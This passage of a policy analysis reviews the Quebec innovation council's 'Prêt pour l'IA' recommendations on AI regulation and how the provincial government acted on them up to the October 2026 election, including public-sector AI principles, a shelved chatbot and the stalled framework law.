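The Council also wanted students from kindergarten to university to learn to use AI and think critically about it (RP-4). In a federal survey, only 55% of Quebecers said they had a good or partial knowledge of AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy found that the official skills guides for each profession were out of date. The nurses' guide, from 2016, did not contain the words "digital" or "AI". RC-13 would create a general guide to AI skills, then versions for particular occupations. RC-14 would add AI to the policy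 on adult education, and RC-15 would help people find courses.

The main obstacle to AI training was a shortage of people who could teach it. Of Quebec's 330,000 information technology workers in 2022, only about 2,200 worked directly in AI or a related field. Under RP-5, institutes such as Mila could train instructors at professional orders and at the colleges' technology transfer centres, who would then train thousands of workers. This is a sensible way to use a few experts, but RP-5 does not mention schoolteachers. For schools, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy looked mainly to outside groups and to RÉCIT, a network that helps teachers use technology but has only 200 specialists for all the schools in the province.

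### Language, culture and data

Generative AI was a poor source of information about Quebec. When a member of the Council's team asked ChatGPT about *La complainte du phoque en Alaska*, a song by the Quebec band Beau Dommage, it invented two famous cover versions and wrongly said that Félix Leclerc had not recorded the song. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy attributed such errors partly to a lack of French and Quebec material in the training data. By one estimate, 90% of GPT-3's training text was in English.

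In RP-9, the Council proposed a bank of high-quality cultural data in French and Indigenous languages, including books, songs, films and government documents. The proposal followed the example of AI Sweden, which was building a similar collection called The Nordic Pile. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted fair rewards for contributors and close collaboration with Indigenous communities. The bank would only help if somebody trained a model on it, and foreign companies might not. In that case, Quebec would need its own developers and the computing power proposed in RP-8.

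Artists were afraid of how their work might be used, so in RC-9 the Council encouraged Quebec to press Ottawa to reform copyright, which is a federal matter. The province has more power over the visibility of its culture online, and in RC-8 the Council urged it to use every means available, including legislation, to increase that visibility. In 2022, French-speaking Quebec performers accounted for only 5.3% of the most-played tracks on streaming services in the province.

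In RP-10, "Prêt pour l'IA" recommends a national strategy for sharing data among companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society. More sharing would help people build useful systems, but Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy found that few organisations could clean, protect and store their data properly. The better practices they recommended in RC-18 should therefore come first.

"Prêt pour l'IA" cited a fake recording that appeared less than 48 hours before a vote in Slovakia, in which a politician and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. RC-7 would give Élections Québec, which runs the province's elections, more resources and a committee of experts to deal with such threats. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also wanted citizens to be able to vote and take part in public debate without using AI or digital platforms.

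"Prêt pour l'IA" cites an estimate that training a single AI system can emit more than 110,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Recommendations RC-10 to RC-12 would support research on less wasteful AI, support international methods for measuring AI's environmental footprint, and help organisations reduce theirs. The Council set no limit on energy use, but it thought common measurements might eventually lead to mandatory disclosure.

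### AI in government

The Council wanted the state to set an example. In RP-11, it recommended that the state immediately start a programme called "IA pour le Québec", with a large dedicated budget for ministries, public agencies, state-owned companies and municipalities. Bodies with essential tasks, such as caring for the sick, educating children and fighting climate change, would receive money first.

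The government already had rules for its own use of AI, but Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy pointed out that the rules predated chatbots such as ChatGPT. They proposed a public register of the AI systems the administration used, so that citizens and journalists could see where the state relied on them. They also wanted Quebec to adopt an equivalent of the federal algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that departments use to rate the risks of an automated decision system. Quebec's version would cover every AI system in the administration, including those that only communicate with the public. Citizens and civil servants would help design and evaluate the systems that affected them.

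These are among the report's most practical safeguards, since the government could introduce many of them through internal rules. But the Council did not make them a condition for launching the programme. A ministry could therefore receive money for a new system before having to register the system or assess its risks. Requiring both before releasing funds would have been safer.

The Council recommended a transitional steering committee on AI governance (RP-12) to keep the work moving while the government prepared a law. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted the government to create it within three months of receiving the report, by April 2024. The committee would decide who should carry out each recommendation and by when. It would have had much to decide, because the Council often recommended a review or a strategy and left the actual measures for later.

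## What has the government done with the report?

The Quebec government acted quickly on the Council's advice about government use of AI, but much more slowly on the framework law. Éric Caire, then the digital minister, responded to parts of the report in an announcement on 29 February 2024, 24 days after its publication. His ministry later cited the report as a source for its 2024–2026 plan for AI in public administration. In the table, "unknown" means that the outcome is not clear from either the announcement or the plan.

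| Recommendation | Status | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of the state's AI systems | Partly done | Made public bodies declare their AI projects |
| Newer rules for the state's own use of AI | Partly done | Issued principles and planned a directive |
| Impact assessment for the state's AI systems | Unknown | Planned an assessment tool |
| "IA pour le Québec", with a large budget (RP-11) | Unknown | Opened a centre of expertise |
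| Transparency about AI (RC-2) | Partly done | Told public bodies, but not companies, to disclose their use of AI |
| Framework law (RP-1) | Not done by 2025, unknown since | Continued its legal analysis |
| Independent authority (RP-2) | Unknown | Gave the digital ministry oversight of public bodies |
| Steering committee by April 2024 (RP-12) | Unknown | Named no committee in its February 2024 announcement |
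| Labour law, research and computing power (RP-3, RP-6, RP-8) | Unknown | Planned studies of AI's effects on public-sector jobs |

### What public bodies must declare

In response to the proposal for a public register, the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) announced that public bodies would have to declare every information asset, project or other initiative that aims to use AI. They would also have to follow any recommendation or framework on AI that the digital ministry issued. The obligation is broad, but the declarations would form a public register only if they were published, and Caire did not promise to publish them.

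By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, including tools for automation, image processing, forecasting and decision support. Jonathan Kelly, the ministry's assistant deputy minister for AI, gave these figures to La Presse Canadienne, whose article L'Écho de Laval published as *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026). The totals suggest that many public bodies are complying, but a patient couldn't use them to find out whether her hospital uses AI.

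Some of the possible uses are sensitive. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique collected information on AI projects in 2024 and used it to illustrate the benefits of AI in its *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025). The examples include managing hospital patient flow, identifying pupils in difficulty and helping doctors make a diagnosis. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had classed diagnosis by generative AI as high-risk, and the public has most reason to know about systems like that.

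### Principles for public bodies

On 27 June 2024, the digital minister issued a statement of principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies. Gilles Bélanger, a later digital minister, replaced the statement on 3 December 2025. The current version, in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025), contains 12 principles. They also apply when a public body buys a system from a supplier, and the body must make sure the supplier respects them.

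The principle on human supervision matters most for safety. It requires public bodies to keep people actively involved in supervising AI and making decisions, particularly when a system can act on its own, as AI agents do. To avoid a loss of control, public bodies need ways to approve, correct or stop what the system does. Bélanger's examples include human approval before critical actions, an emergency stop and real-time monitoring. These measures are more specific than the Council's advice on loss of control, but his order covers only how the state uses AI, not how companies train it.

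Under the other principles, public bodies remain fully responsible for what their systems do, must explain decisions clearly to the people affected and must tell the public when they use AI. They should also reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers and, where possible, favour Quebec or other Canadian companies that host their services in Quebec. This could conflict with the principle of reliability if a foreign system makes fewer mistakes. The order does not rank the principles, so each body will have to decide how to weigh them.

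The order's main weakness is enforcement. It describes how a public body can show that it complies, for example by obtaining a written opinion from its information security officer, but it provides for no inspections or penalties. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system could cite the principle that public bodies must explain their decisions, but the order gives them nowhere to complain. The independent authority the Council proposed would have handled complaints and imposed penalties.

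The 2024–2026 plan would make some of these principles more binding. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique intended to require public bodies to identify every service that uses AI and to label the images, video and audio they generate with it. It also planned to propose a directive on responsibility for AI and on automated decisions, and to develop a tool for assessing risks and impacts, similar to the federal questionnaire that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted Quebec to adapt. The tool's value will depend on whether a bad result can stop a project, which the plan does not address.

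The reflection also unintentionally delayed a consultation of citizens on the use of AI in public administration, which the ministry postponed because the Council was running its own exercise. One objective of the new plan is to maintain a dialogue with citizens, but the only measure under it in the Gouvernement du Québec's summary is to find ways for AI to narrow the digital divide. The postponed consultation is still worth holding, since most people who answered the Council's questionnaire were specialists of some kind.

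### The chatbot and the test environment

In February 2024 Caire also announced trials to automate invoicing and civil servants' insurance forms, and a trial of a generative AI chatbot for Données Québec, the government's open data portal. By November officials had told the deputy minister that the chatbot had problems with conversation flow, complex requests, errors and slow replies. They also found that the products on the market were immature and that only generic chatbots could be built quickly with them.

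The government then decided against launching a chatbot on Québec.ca, its main website for public services. Kelly said the error rate in the 2024 trial had been too high. This was sensible, because wrong answers about public services can cost people money or make them miss a deadline. But the public learned of the decision only in July 2026, after La Presse Canadienne obtained the officials' note through an access to information request (L'Écho de Laval, 2026). A public register that included trial results would have revealed the problems much earlier.

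For now, the government is using chatbots internally. A call-centre employee, for example, can use one to find the answer to a caller's question more quickly, and can catch its mistakes if she knows the subject well enough. Kelly told La Presse Canadienne that the public might eventually use these tools directly, but he gave no timetable and said each ministry or agency would decide when. The 2024 trial is a poor guide to what newer models can do, so public bodies will need new tests before they decide.

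Some of that testing could take place at Université Laval in Quebec City. In August 2026 the university announced a secure environment where public employees and researchers will try out practical uses of AI (Université Laval, 2026). The government is contributing 2.1 million dollars over two years and may add another million for a third year. The university's Institut intelligence et données will help supervise the experiments and identify the limits of each use. This is a good way to find errors before they affect anyone, but the sum is small compared with the large budget the Council wanted in RP-11. The university did not present the project as a response to the Council's report, although its rector, Sophie D'Amours, also chairs the Council's board.

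### The framework law and who would apply it

The digital ministry committed in measure 7.1 of its plan to working on a legal framework suited to developing and deploying AI. This sounds much like the Council's first recommendation, but the ministry marked the measure as a continuation of its 2021–2023 plan, so the work did not begin with the Council's report.

The ministry also promised less than the Council had asked for. The Council had concluded that a new law was required, but the ministry said only that it would keep analysing how existing law applied to AI, take account of other governments' recent AI laws, and prepare proposals for new legislation "if required". The ministry had some reason to wait, since Quebec could learn from other governments' mistakes. But it set no date for a decision, and the people a law would protect remain without that protection in the meantime.

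The digital ministry has some of the powers that the Council wanted to give an independent authority, but only over public bodies. It requires these bodies to declare their projects and can impose frameworks on them. It also promotes AI through its new centre of expertise, whose stated aims include better services and lower costs. A ministry that wants its projects to succeed may be slow to find fault with them, which is a good reason to have an overseer independent of the executive.

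Caire presented the centre as a response to the Council's advice on training civil servants and managing strategic AI projects. The centre could not replace the steering committee in RP-12, which was meant to oversee the whole report. Most measures that can be traced to the report were ones the digital ministry could take alone. The others needed several ministries or the National Assembly, and a committee with authority across the government would have been most useful for those.

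### Work, research and culture

The ministry's plan does little to carry out the recommendations on work. It continues earlier studies of how AI will change jobs in public administration and adds a training strategy for public employees. Neither measure would protect a warehouse worker from AI surveillance, a problem that the labour law review in RP-3 could address.

In its 2025–2026 budget, the government created the CRIC, a refundable tax credit for research, innovation and commercialisation that replaced eight existing measures. The credit may help AI companies, but it drew on the Council's separate April 2024 report on business research. The credit is not evidence that the government followed the Council's advice on AI safety research or shared computing power.

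In May 2025, the government also introduced Bill 109 to make French-language culture easier to find on digital platforms. The Council had recommended using legislation for this purpose in RC-8. But Quebec's cultural sector had its own reasons to want such a law, so the shared aim does not show that the report prompted the bill.

### The Council turns to adoption

In its impact report, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec described the reflection and put the number of complementary recommendations at 27 instead of 25, but named no government measure that followed from them. It did credit its report on business research with inspiring the CRIC. The impact report understates the influence of *Prêt pour l'IA*, which the digital ministry had cited in both the February 2024 announcement and the 2024–2026 plan.

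Since the report, the Council has worked mainly to help organisations adopt AI. Its IA Québec team runs a podcast and a directory of more than 700 AI organisations, and has recruited experts to answer questions from organisations that want to use AI. The Council is also working with the Union des municipalités du Québec on AI training for towns of all sizes. This may help with the shortage of skills that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy described, but it does not fill the gaps they found in the law.

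The Council's requests to the government show the same priorities. *Budget 2026-2027*, its brief for the government's pre-budget consultations, lists *Prêt pour l'IA* among the Council's achievements. The brief's first five recommendations concern research incentives, support for businesses, data, and the Council's own funding and mandate, and none asks for an AI law. The Council was worried about the economy because its preliminary survey results showed that the share of Quebec companies with at least one innovation project had fallen from 69% to 55% since 2024. It was also asking for $4.8 million a year for three years, and because it needed the government to renew its budget, it was poorly placed to press for a law the government has put off.

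### Obvia's assessment with UNESCO

On 27 February 2026, the research observatory Obvia launched an outside assessment of how prepared Quebec is to govern AI, using a method developed by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Obvia's *Faire le point sur l'intégration responsable de l'IA au Québec* (2026) describes the method as a set of more than 120 mostly qualitative questions, on subjects ranging from data policy and the environment to work and health. The result will be a diagnosis with recommendations rather than a score. UNESCO was due to publish the final report in autumn 2026.

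About 70 countries have used the first version of the method. Quebec is among the first subnational governments to try it and the first of them to use the revised version. The assessment could show where the province's policies fall short of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which would be a useful check on the government's claims of progress.

However, it is not fully independent. Quebec's ministry of international relations commissioned it, and officials from that ministry, the digital ministry and the economy ministry sit on its 17-member steering committee. The committee also includes Anne Nguyen, who directed the Council's work on AI, Réjean Roy, now at the research consortium IVADO, and Sophie Fallaha, who co-led one of the reflection's themes. They know the subject well, but some of them are helping to assess policies that they or their employers shaped. The committee's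 task also differs from the one in RP-12, because it guides a study and cannot tell ministries to carry out the Council's recommendations.

### New governments and a missing federal law

The Council had wanted Quebec's law to fit with federal law, but AIDA lapsed with Bill C-27 when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A new national AI strategy followed in 2026. *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* (2026), a Droit-inc article for the province's lawyers, describes the strategy in its title as a structure without a regulatory framework. AIDA's failure removed the risk that Quebec's law would clash with the federal bill, which had worried lawyers at BLG. It also strengthened the case for a Quebec law, because companies in the province had no general federal AI law to follow either. But if Quebec legislates first, it may have to amend its law later to fit whatever Ottawa adopts.

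Quebec's government changed several times. By the time the Council published its impact report, Pierre Fitzgibbon, who commissioned the reflection, had left the economy ministry, and Jean Boulet held both that ministry and the labour ministry. The digital ministry passed from Caire to Bélanger and then to France-Élaine Duranceau. Premier François Legault resigned on 15 April 2026 and Christine Fréchette replaced him, according to Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues (2026) in *Coups d'œil parlementaires*, a review by the National Assembly's library. Fréchette opened a new session on 5 May, five months before the general election. Each new minister had less reason to defend a report that someone else had requested.

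Fréchette's party, the Coalition avenir Québec, lost all its seats on 5 October. The Parti Québécois, led by Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, won 59 and formed a minority government, according to Planète 100.3's *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois* (2026). CP24's *Leaders react as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026) reported that the party's victory could lead to a third referendum on sovereignty. Preparing for one would leave less time for other legislation.

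During the campaign, the Parti Québécois promised a cyberdefence agency and more resources for the privacy regulator. The extra resources could help people affected by AI, because the regulator enforces Law 25, including its rules on automated decisions. In Hackfest's *Élection québécoise 2026*, a comparison of the parties' digital policies, the left-wing party Québec solidaire made the clearest commitment to regulating AI. It proposed rules based on transparency, privacy and copyright, but no agency to apply them. The Conservatives wanted to relax Law 25 for small businesses. Québec solidaire won nine seats, enough to give the government a majority for an AI law if the two parties agreed on one.

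On 21 October Plamondon appointed Anne Nguyen, a newly elected member of his party, as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs. CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026) adds that he had praised her expertise in AI during the campaign. She is very probably the same Anne Nguyen who directed the Council's work on AI. If so, she already knows the report's recommendations well, although her work at the Council was mainly about adopting AI rather than regulating it.
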